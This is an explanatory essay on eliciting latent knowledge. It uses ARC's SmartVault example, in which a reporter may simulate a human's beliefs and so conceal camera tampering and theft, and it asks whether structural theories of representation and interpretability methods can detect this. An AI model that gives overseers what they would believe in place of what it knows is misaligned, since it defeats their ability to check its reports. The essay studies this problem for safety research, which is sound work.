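# Structural resemblance as a test of whether an AI reporter reads its world model or simulates a human

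## Two ways an AI reporter can answer, and why behaviour does not tell them apart

In AI safety research, eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained model to report the facts that its computations already track, including facts its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. A model trained to answer questions about what another model knows can do well either by reading its answers off the other model's representation of the world or by working out what a human would believe and saying that.

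Structural theories of representation, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, hold that internal states get their content from a resemblance the system can use, in which relations among the states match relations among things in the world. If one of these theories is right, the difference between the two ways of answering may be something an investigator could look for inside the network.

### The SmartVault

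Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for any human to know how to operate it, so an AI runs it. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. Humans judge the forecast footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks actions whose footage the second model rates highly.

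Some of those actions look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system that is supposed to protect the diamond what happened than compete with it. A predictor that forecasts the footage accurately, including what a tampered camera will show when its picture no longer matches the room, must have some internal state that varies with whether tampering took place. They say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they offer informal signs of knowledge instead of a definition. A world-model variable is an internal state that the predictor uses to keep track of a fact in this way.

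To read these variables, the developers add a reporter, a second output branch that shares most of the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans have to supply its training answers, and they can label only the situations they understand. So in the simplest scheme, a weak AI runs the vault using plans that a human can follow. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer truthfully in hard ones.

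### The direct translator and the human simulator

As a test case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor forecasts using a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes stand for variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it, and each value of a variable has a probability given the values of the variables it depends on. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the joint probability of everything else, and outputs a distribution over the second part of the video. The human labellers also have a Bayes net, with its own nodes. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of their other nodes, and answer from the nodes the question concerns.

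The paper acknowledges that no real network or person works this neatly. But a training method that works for every predictor would have to work for this one.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that point, and sets the human node to match. Then it answers from the nodes the human would have used.

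The human simulator takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part. It runs the human's own inference on these, so it reports what the human would believe after watching, whereas the translator reports what the human ought to believe. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning the map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which the simulator does not need.

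An example with three yes-or-no variables, used throughout, shows where the two reporters differ. Let D = 1 when the diamond is present, C = 1 when the camera is sound, and S = 1 when the screen shows a diamond. A sound camera shows what is there, so S = D when C = 1. A tampered camera always shows a diamond, so S = 1 when C = 0. Together, these give S = 1 − C(1 − D). The direct translator answers D, while the simulator answers what a trusting human would infer from the screen, which is S.

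| Diamond (D) | Camera (C) | Screen (S) | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | present | present | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | gone | gone | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | present | present | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | gone | present | no |

ARC's training set contains some clumsy tampering that any viewer would spot. The table leaves it out because it would not change the comparison. A labeller who notices the tampering labels the scene correctly, and so does a simulation of that labeller.

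The two reporters disagree only in the last row, but a search that chooses plans by the reporter's answers makes that case more likely, because it favours any plan that earns a "present". If the reporter is a simulator, a plan that loses the diamond and doctors the camera to hide the loss scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe, so the incentive to tamper returns.

### What training can and cannot separate

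If every training label is correct, both reporters answer every training question correctly. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the loss does not favour either one. Mistaken labels favour the simulator. If a fraction ε of the training scenes are thefts behind a tampered camera, and the labeller has marked them "present", the translator has an error rate of ε and the simulator an error rate of zero. *ELK Proposal*, a later post on the same problem, gives the reason, which is that the simulator reproduces the process that made the labels.

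In the toy case, a single correctly labelled example of D = 0, C = 0 would distinguish the two ways of answering, but someone has to supply that label. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), a set of test datasets for a closely related problem, deliberately excludes tampering from its trusted data because a true label for a tampered case would need a further measurement, such as a human inspecting the data. The aim is to find methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled. Staged examples might not help either, because it may be too hard for people to build a convincing fake while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth.

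Christiano and colleagues consider staging attacks in which one human operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and supplies the labels. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. This counts against the simple simulator, but not against a reporter that makes the best inference it can with human concepts and checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter passes every staged test but still fails when a plan depends on something outside human understanding. Their example is a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt memory under conditions that look innocuous. They also imagine AI assistants that extend human understanding, but the same problem remains beyond the new limit,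 because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss) may pick up some kinds of knowledge more easily than assisted science can.

None of this shows that training would produce a simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. That is about as strong a claim as the argument here supports, and one agent may still be much more likely than the other. There is some reason for optimism about the odds. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) apply ARC's pair of reporters to present-day language models. They cite findings that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrects some of the weaker model's mistakes.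 If direct translation is the simpler function, training might produce it without further intervention. But they also expect models to fit systematic errors, where a simple but unwanted rule removes a lot of loss. ARC's proposed penalties on bad reporters are attempts to shift these odds. Even with good odds, a developer who has a finished reporter still does not know which kind it is.

### Activations, probes and interventions

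Christiano and colleagues conclude that information beyond the reporter's behaviour seems necessary. The obvious place to look for it is inside the network.

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "component" for any part that takes in a signal, processes it and passes on a result, such as a neuron or a whole layer. An activation is the number or list of numbers that a component outputs for a particular input. Activations vary with the input, while the network's parameters are fixed after training. If the predictor keeps track of D, some pattern in its activations must differ between scenes with the diamond and scenes without it.

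A probe is a small model trained to read a property off those numbers. To make one for D, a researcher runs the predictor on many scenes, records the activations, labels each scene "present" or "gone", and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, it picks out a direction in the space of activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a probe's success shows only a correlation. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they suggest using probes to form hypotheses and other methods, especially causal interventions, to confirm them.

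The problem with the table also affects probes. In scenes where C = 1, the labels for D and S are identical, so a probe trained on those scenes may have learned either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". In that study, the prescribed answer was always true in "ally" trials and always false in "rival" trials. A probe fitted on ally trials could be tracking the truth or the prescribed answer, and these would lead to opposite results on rival trials. Even if a probe ranks the rival trials backwards, this does not show that information about the truth has gone, because flipping the probe's score gives a ranking that follows the truth. Probing a model's internals therefore does not resolve premise-level ambiguity if the probe relies on the same labels.

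An intervention changes an activation in the middle of a run to see what changes downstream. The researcher may set the activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to the value it had on another input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the last method on a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They run the network on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and save the activations. Then they run it on the sound of rain and replace the output of one module in the first block with the saved version. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rises from 0.002 to 7.753, and its classification changes from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changes the classification.

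In the vault, an experiment of this type could separate the reporters on a scene where their answers agree. In an ordinary training scene with D = 1 and C = 1, the experimenter could overwrite the predictor's state for the screen to S = 0 and leave its state for the diamond at 1. The direct translator would still answer "present", but the simulator would switch to "gone". Overwriting the diamond's state would be less useful, because the predictor computes S from D, so the change would reach the simulator through the screen. The experiment requires already knowing which activations carry D and which carry S.

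### The argument for an internal test

Together, these points suggest that one could check a reporter without catching it in a lie. The argument below is this reference's reconstruction, not ARC's, and later sections test each of its premises.

1. Behaviour in training does not separate the direct translator from the human simulator.
2. The two differ in which internal states fix the answer: the predictor's state for the diamond in one case, and in the other its state for the screen, together with whatever works out a human's response to it.
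3. A structural theory of representation says what those states represent.
4. Interpretability research can find out which states fix the answer.
5. So an investigator can check from inside whether a reporter is direct.

The first premise is true by construction in the toy example, and it motivates the rest. The conclusion depends on the other three premises, and the third is the most open to challenge, because an intervention can show that an answer depends on a certain activation, but swapping its values isn't enough on its own to show that the activation represents the diamond.

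Christiano and colleagues worry that, even in the easy case where a single neuron represents whether the model thinks the diamond is there, an investigator might find a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" and mistake it for the right one. They suggest looking at how the neuron relates to other neurons, which is already a structural idea. They also admit that they cannot say precisely what the translator's functions from predictor nodes to human nodes should do, or even why such functions should exist. Intuitively, they think that each Bayes net somehow corresponds to reality, that this correspondence is why it predicts well, and that translation combines the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to the world and then from the world to the human's net. They think that a better philosophical account of this relationship is one possible approach to the whole problem, though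 it may not be necessary. A theory that derives content from structural correspondences, and from the success they explain, is a natural candidate.

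## How a resemblance of structure could give an internal state its content

Suppose an investigator finds a pattern in the predictor's activations that is on when the diamond is in the vault and off when it is gone. Before she can call the pattern a representation of the diamond, she has to explain why it represents anything. The cushion under the diamond has a dent exactly when the diamond is there, but few people would say the dent represents the diamond. She also has to explain why the pattern represents the diamond and not the image on the screen, since in ordinary scenes it tracks both. And because the predictor can be mistaken, she has to explain how the pattern could be on and be wrong.

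Philosophers call what a state represents its content. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) takes three requirements for a representation from the philosopher William Ramsey: it is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content bears on what it causes. Morgan also separates what makes a state a representation from what gives it one content and not another. A theory can answer the second question but handle the first poorly. For example, Ramsey objects that Ruth Millikan's theory of content makes adrenaline a representation of situations that call for strenuous activity, although readying the body for action seems no more representational than filtering blood.

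The explanation can't appeal to someone who reads the state. A word plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that explaining the thoughts in the same way would start a regress. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, likewise rules out definitions of representation that use words such as "means" or "refers", because they would be circular. So a pattern in a network can't get its content from the label an investigator attaches to it.

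Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. *How Does Mind Matter?* (O'Brien, 2015) describes them as dominant for nearly half a century. They have trouble explaining how a state can misrepresent something. If a good fake activates the predictor's pattern as reliably as the diamond does, then on a simple causal theory the pattern represents "diamond or good fake", and a predictor that takes the fake for the diamond has made no mistake. Cummins describes the same problem with a horse that triggers a representation of a cow, and he finds the known solutions unconvincing. Structural theories start from resemblance instead of causation.

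### First-order and second-order resemblance

The simplest kind of resemblance is a shared property, as when a plaster model of a cathedral has the cathedral's shape. O'Brien calls this first-order resemblance. He accepts Cummins's objection to it as an account of the mind, which is that a brain that represents a red ball does not contain anything red and round. Likewise, nothing in a network becomes hard and transparent when the predictor represents a diamond.

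The dot for a station on a city map has almost nothing in common with a station, but dots that are close together stand for places that are close together. This is second-order resemblance, in which relations among the vehicles (the things that do the representing) match relations among the things they represent. The relation need not be the same on both sides. Heemskerk and Piccinini's *Predication as Structural Representation* describes a contour map on which lines that are closer together stand for steeper ground, so distance on the paper matches gradient in the land. In the same way, relations among numbers in a network could match the layout of a vault.

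### A map of four places

To state this exactly, take a set V of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set W of things in the world with a relation Q among them. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024), uses Shea's definition. There is a structural correspondence between the two if some function f maps V onto W, so that every member of W has at least one vehicle, and for all vehicles v₁ and v₂

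R(v₁, v₂) ↔ Q(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

The double arrow means that the relation holds between two vehicles if and only if the matching relation holds between the things they map to. A homomorphism needs only the left-to-right arrow, so the vehicles may leave out some of the world's relations but may not add any. An isomorphism needs the double arrow and also requires the mapping to be one-to-one, with a single vehicle for each thing.

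Consider a map at a scale of 1 centimetre to 100 metres, with dots for a station, a market, a castle and a bridge. The station, market and castle lie on a line from west to east, and the bridge is due north of the market.

| Pair | On the map (cm) | In the town (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Station and market | 5 | 500 |
| Market and castle | 9 | 900 |
| Market and bridge | 12 | 1,200 |
| Station and bridge | 13 | 1,300 |
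| Station and castle | 14 | 1,400 |
| Castle and bridge | 15 | 1,500 |

For each distance r, let R hold between dots that are r centimetres apart and Q between places that are 100r metres apart. If each dot maps to the place it is labelled with, all six distances match, and the mapping is an isomorphism. If the labels are then erased, there are 24 ways to pair the four dots with the four places, but only one preserves the distances, because all six differ. Someone who knew the town could therefore work out which place each dot stood for without the labels.

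A coarser relation leaves more possible pairings of dots with places. If R means "less than 10 centimetres apart" and Q means "less than a kilometre apart", they hold only between the station and the market and between the market and the castle. Swapping the station and the castle preserves these relations, so two pairings are possible. A second dot for the market, 2 millimetres from the first, could also map to the market without breaking the correspondence, though the mapping would no longer be one-to-one. O'Brien expects the resemblances that matter for representation to be generally weaker than isomorphism. This presumably applies to networks too, where many slightly different activation patterns may represent one state of affairs.

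All this depends on first choosing dots and distances as the parts and relations to compare. A sheet of paper has many others, such as the darkness of the ink at different spots. Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* objects for this reason to Cummins's claim that a given map simply is or is not isomorphic to Chicago. Isomorphism holds between structures, and a structure is a set of objects with a chosen set of relations among them.

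### What the relations among vehicles do

A resemblance could hold without affecting what a system does. In the theory that O'Brien and Opie (2004) developed in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, physical relations among the vehicles, the internal states that do the representing, mirror relations among the represented objects and also help to cause behaviour. O'Brien later illustrates this with a thermostat in which a strip of two metals bends as the air cools and eventually closes a circuit that lights the furnace. Each curvature of the strip is a vehicle caused by the temperature, and the order of the curvatures also matches the order of the temperatures.

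O'Brien asks which of these facts explains the thermostat's control of the furnace. The furnace would still come on at the right time if the strip's shape correlated with the temperature without any causal link, but not if the air heated the strip without changing its shape. He therefore credits the match between shape and temperature. But a furnace with a single set point depends only on whether the strip has bent far enough, so the full ordering of curvatures may not matter. Determining whether a system uses a correspondence or merely has one requires a separate test.

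In the thermostat, the metal's curvatures are themselves ordered by size, since one is greater than another whatever the circuit does. O'Brien and Opie call this structural resemblance. They use "functional resemblance" when the matching relations are causal. *Functional resemblance and the internalization of rules* (O'Brien and Opie, 2001) gives the example of an adding machine. Tokens for 2 and 3 cause it to produce a token for 5, and the shapes of the tokens do not matter as long as causes and effects follow the sums. The planets also conform to a law, Newton's law of gravitation, but O'Brien and Opie deny that the solar system represents that law. A computer simulation does represent the planets, because its programmers arrange its states to mirror them.

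Resemblance alone cannot supply that direction, since the planets resemble the simulation as much as the simulation resembles them. Nelson Goodman made this a standard objection, noting that a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington without the Duke representing the painting. O'Brien accepts the point and adds that a vehicle represents something only if it changes how the system using it is disposed to behave towards that thing. The thermostat's dispositions concern the air around it, so its strip can represent only air temperatures. Resemblance then settles only which temperature goes with which curvature. O'Brien leaves open whether his account, worked out for one very simple device, scales up to more sophisticated minds.

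In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) also trained a series of small colour classifiers, reproducing earlier work in which such a network got more than 90 per cent of its answers right. Each has 61 inputs for the light that a surface reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, three units in a middle layer, and five outputs for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Every input therefore produces a point in a three-dimensional space of middle-layer activity, and on the conventional account, the vehicles of representation are patterns of activity like these. O'Brien and Opie find that account inadequate and base their own on what the connection weights represent. If they are right, an investigator who trains probes only on activations may miss some of the vehicles.

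### Content, target and error

Cummins builds his theory around error. In his main example, a chess program looks ahead along a line of moves and has to represent the resulting position. It builds a matrix that represents a different position, a stalemate, so it wrongly evaluates the line as ending in stalemate and rejects a move. The content of the matrix is the stalemate position, because its entries are arranged like the pieces in that position. Its target is the position after the moves, because the function of this step in the program is to represent that position.

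"Error lives in the gap between target and content," Cummins writes. The same matrix would be correct if the program had produced it to represent the stalemate. A mechanism's function and the state of the world together determine the target. A variable called CURRENT_POSITION has the current position as its target, whatever matrix the program stores there, because the rest of the program treats the variable's value as the current position.

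Suppose a visitor takes the four-place map to a second town that also has a station, a market, a castle and a bridge. There, the market is 900 metres east of the station, the castle is 500 metres beyond the market, and the bridge is 1,200 metres north of the market. The visitor measures 5 centimetres from station to market on the map, walks 500 metres and finds no market. The map still shows the first town's layout, but its target is now the second town, and the error is the mismatch between the two layouts.

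A visitor who wants the castle does better. The map puts it 14 centimetres from the station, and in the second town it is indeed 1,400 metres away. But one successful trip doesn't make the map accurate. In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, Cummins distinguishes accuracy, which comes in degrees, from effectiveness. A map that omits and distorts many features may serve a reader better than an accurate one that is too crowded to read.

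The second town has the same six distances as the first, but with the station and the castle exchanged. The map is therefore also isomorphic to the second town if the "station" dot stands for the castle and the "castle" dot for the station. A human visitor can rule out this reading because the names are printed on the map, but activations have no such labels.

Millikan raises this kind of objection against Cummins, who lets content depend on structure and target even when the system cannot use the structure. She points out that a data structure could represent any chess position under some reading, so something has to fix the reading. Her candidate is the rule that selection or learning has designed the user of the representation to follow. Cummins resists theories that derive content from use because he thinks they cannot allow for error. But Millikan's rule does allow for error, because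 it is based on proper use, and a system can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Her argument seems stronger, though her account makes content depend on more than structure.

Distinguishing content from target also clarifies how the two reporters differ. Suppose the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The simulator's internal state has the content "present", which is wrong if its target is the diamond and correct if its target is what the human will believe. The reporter's function would have to determine which target the state has, but the training labels were consistent with both.

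### Place cells and present organisation

The standard biological case of second-order resemblance is the rat's internal map of space, the first case study in Shea's chapter on structural correspondence. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, neurons called place cells each fire mostly when the animal is in one particular place. That alone would make each cell a detector for a place. The resemblance is in the relations between cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together or in quick succession, while cells for distant places do not, so firing together corresponds to the places being close. The cells' positions in the brain do not form the map, since neighbouring cells may respond to places far apart.

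Place cells can also fire in the order of their places along a route while the rat is standing still. This is some evidence that the rat's brain uses the relations among the cells to plan, though the recording alone does not show that the rat's choice depends on them. These relations are largely causal, with activity in one cell helping to cause activity in another, so place cells look closer to O'Brien and Opie's adding machine than to the thermostat.

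Part of the appeal of structural theories is that they tie content to a system's present organisation. O'Brien's argument starts from a conflict among three common beliefs: that mental states cause behaviour because of their content, that the brain's intrinsic properties do not determine content, and that the brain causes behaviour through its intrinsic properties alone. The structure of the vehicles, the physical states that carry content, can explain what those states do inside the system because it is physically there, whereas a causal link to the world cannot explain this by itself. Someone inspecting a trained network is well placed to use such a theory, even if she knows little about how the network's states came about, because she has the weights and can record the activations. But she also needs to know about the world, since O'Brien grants that every theory of content has to invoke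 some relation between mind and world, and to find a resemblance she must compare the two.

The toy vault shows how much the inspector could learn from structure alone. A state with two values, such as the predictor's state for the diamond, has almost no structure of its own and matches anything else with two values, so its relations to the states for the camera and the screen have to single it out. In the vault, the screen is empty only when the diamond is gone and the camera is sound. But if the inspector reads "the diamond is present" as "the camera is tampered with", and "the camera is sound" as "the diamond is gone", the rule S = 1 − C(1 − D) is still true. This reading swaps the ordinary scene, with the diamond present and the camera sound, for a theft behind a doctored camera, which is the one case where the two reporters disagree. A real predictor would have many more variables, and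 some of them, such as the state of the vault door, might be related to the diamond and the camera in different ways, which would rule out the swapped reading. Critics of structural theories doubt that extra structure would be enough, because they think matching structures are everywhere.

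## Why matching structures are too easy to find

The criticism goes back to a dispute about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing only how many things the world contains, because any collection of the right size can be given any structure.

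### Newman's proof

The proof is very short. Take a set V of vehicles and a set W of things in the world, with a relation Q among the things. Suppose V and W have the same number of members, and let f be any one-to-one mapping of V onto W. Now define a relation R on the vehicles:

R(v₁, v₂) if and only if Q(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

By definition, f meets the condition for a structural correspondence, and since f is one-to-one, it is an isomorphism. The only fact the proof uses about the vehicles is their number. If there are more vehicles than things, f can send several vehicles to the same thing and still be a structural correspondence.

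For example, take four activation patterns in a network, numbered 1 to 4, and the four places on the town map. Let Q be "less than a kilometre apart", which links the station to the market and the market to the castle. There are 24 ways to pair the patterns with the places, and every one of them yields a relation R that matches Q perfectly. Here are three:

| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 | Pairs that R links |
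|---|---|---|---|---|
| station | market | castle | bridge | 1–2, 2–3 |
| bridge | station | market | castle | 2–3, 3–4 |
| market | bridge | station | castle | 1–3, 1–4 |

The 24 pairings give 12 different relations, because swapping the station and the castle does not change Q. With the exact distances in place of Q, all 24 pairings give different results.

Only one pairing worked for the dots on the town map, because the distances on the paper were given in advance. Here R is made up afterwards to fit the pairing. Newman himself says that the only important statements about structure concern the structure that a definite, given relation sets up. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) likewise says that it is trivial for some relation on the vehicles to match a relation in the world, but very demanding for two relations chosen beforehand to match.

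Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, part of which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He wrote that he had read Newman's article "with great interest and some dismay". He had been assuming all along that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we don't, and that this overlap is a relation we can perceive. So he needed at least one relation that he knew by some means other than its structure, and so does an investigator who wants to find representations in a network.

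### Interpretations made to fit the answers

The same freedom appears when developers train a reporter. In logic, an interpretation assigns things in some domain to the words of a set of sentences, and it is a model of the sentences if it makes them all true. Here the teacher's answers are the sentences, the predictor's states are the domain, and the reporter supplies a dictionary from the words to the states. Gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes the answers true. Even if training could produce only translators, which always answer according to their dictionary, nothing described so far would make it select the right dictionary.

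The intended dictionary pairs "diamond" with the predictor's state for the diamond. A scrambled dictionary pairs it with another state that happens to vary in the same way during training or has the same relations to its neighbours. The larger the predictor is compared with the number of training answers, the more scrambled dictionaries there are likely to be. More training answers will rule out many of them, since few things in the world match exactly. But unlike a memorised list, a scrambled dictionary gets some unseen questions right, because if it makes some sentences true, it also makes true whatever follows logically from them. Where the teacher is mistaken, a scrambled dictionary can fit the answers better than the intended one.

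In the toy vault, a dictionary could translate "the diamond is present" as "the diamond is present or the camera is tampered with". By the rule S = 1 − C(1 − D), this translation is true exactly when the screen shows a diamond, so it makes a trusting teacher's answers true in all four scenes, including the theft behind a tampered camera. A reporter with this dictionary gives the human simulator's answers, even though it reads only the predictor's states for the diamond and the camera, as a direct translator might, and not its state for the screen.

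This reporter would also pass the intervention suggested earlier, since overwriting the screen's state in an ordinary scene leaves its answer at "present". To distinguish it from a direct translator, the experimenter has to change the camera's state as well. In an undisguised theft, with D = 0 and C = 1, setting C to 0 switches this reporter's answer from "gone" to "present", while a direct translator still answers "gone".

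A reporter could go further by working out what the teacher would say and then constructing an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes that answer true. The second step is possible in principle because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a model for every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. The reporter could even use a new interpretation for each question. This seems contrived, since a reporter that has already worked out the teacher's answer could just give it. Perhaps training could find a way to build the interpretations without simulating the teacher first, but that is speculation. Still, the procedure shows how little it means for an answer to be true of the predictor's states under some interpretation.

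Demopoulos and Friedman find the same construction in an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam starts with a consistent theory whose observable predictions are all true, and a mathematical model of it with as many elements as the world has objects. He pairs the elements with the objects in any way at all, and each theoretical term refers to whatever its counterpart in the model is paired with. The theory then comes out true as a matter of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that an account of reference has to exclude such interpretations, because whether a theory is true is something scientists discover. Whether a reporter is telling the truth is also something that has to be discovered.

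### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interpretability researchers might hope to avoid this problem, because they test their interpretations by intervening. Under a common standard called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if its internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. To test a mapping, researchers replace part of the network's state with its value from another input and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers often transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and make the swap in the new coordinates. Most allow only linear maps.

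Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has activations that would lead to each output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

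Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activations still identify the input. The alignment map can recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and make that value one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map's inverse gives activations from which the remaining layers will produce the algorithm's answer. As in Newman's proof, the mapping supplies the structure it is supposed to reveal. Newman's relations only had to hold between the right pairs, but this mapping also reproduces the effects of interventions, so appealing to causes is not enough to answer him.

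The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They began with a small three-layer network that receives four groups of numbers and computes whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. For two algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities as intermediate steps, accuracy with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, but accuracy with a non-linear map was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent. For a third algorithm, which copies the first group and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

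They then tested the Pythia language models, which have 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names recur. Only the models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to randomly initialised ones. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks. These results therefore suggest that in practice a flexible map can match an algorithm to even more networks than the theorem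 guarantees.

Simple mappings can also allow too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, meaning the parts that might do the computation alone, and 85 of these reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

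They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like them under interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places.

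Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell as they added gates, up to about four, and then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for structural theories, since a predictor has to forecast many things with the same states.

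These are toy networks, and some of the disagreement is harmless. If two circuits both track the diamond, it hardly matters which one an investigator finds. The disagreement would matter if a reporter's answer came from the diamond's state under one explanation and from the screen's state under another, because the two explanations would predict different answers about a hidden theft. Méloux and colleagues did not study reporters, but their tests allow both kinds of disagreement.

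### Allowing only natural relations

Newman argues that his objection still holds if R must be a real relation among the vehicles and not one that someone has read back from the world. He calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like a relation defined by a list of pairs. Excluding such relations doesn't help, he argues, because it is easy to find non-fictitious ones that link the same things. If the known structure lets us name four events a, α, β and γ, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links a to each of the others, and it isn't just a list. Ruling out relations like this one would require counting only important relations, and Newman sees no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they link. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, facing a similar difficulty in 1928, proposed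 to treat the "natural" relations as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman against this proposal.

Someone inspecting a network is in a better position than Russell, however, because she can measure how far apart two activation patterns are, or how strongly one unit drives another, before comparing anything with the world. If distances between patterns then match distances between places, she has learned something about the network. But she still has many physical relations to choose from, because she can vary the distance measure, the layer and the group of units. If she tries them all and keeps whichever fits, she regains some of the freedom that restricting herself to physical relations was meant to remove.

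A natural relation can also match more than one thing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses language models whose activation patterns for names of similar colours tend to be close together. He warns that this match with the colours may be a coincidence, or may arise because the patterns match some other structure that resembles the relations among colours. For a model trained on text, an obvious candidate is the way people use colour words. The same problem arises in the vault, where a structure that matches the diamond may also match its picture on the screen.

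It is also unclear whether content requires a natural relation. Shea gives the example of honeybees whose dances show the distance to nectar. In a simplified code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, so one waggle means 300 metres and three mean 100. In a scrambled code, one to five waggles mean 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres respectively. If the watching bees had always flown the scrambled distances and found nectar there, the scrambled code would give the content of the dances, at least on Millikan's theory. The orderly code's advantage is that it covers new cases. It gives 50 metres for six waggles, which the scrambled list doesn't include.

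### Allowing only simple mappings

Two results support limiting maps to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so the map had apparently learned facts about particular names. They conclude that interpretability researchers should pay more attention to whether their maps generalise.

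But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. They may also miss real representations, since other researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A researcher who allows any map, however, will find whatever she looks for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. Even very simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer, as the thousands of interpretations of the XOR network show, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either.

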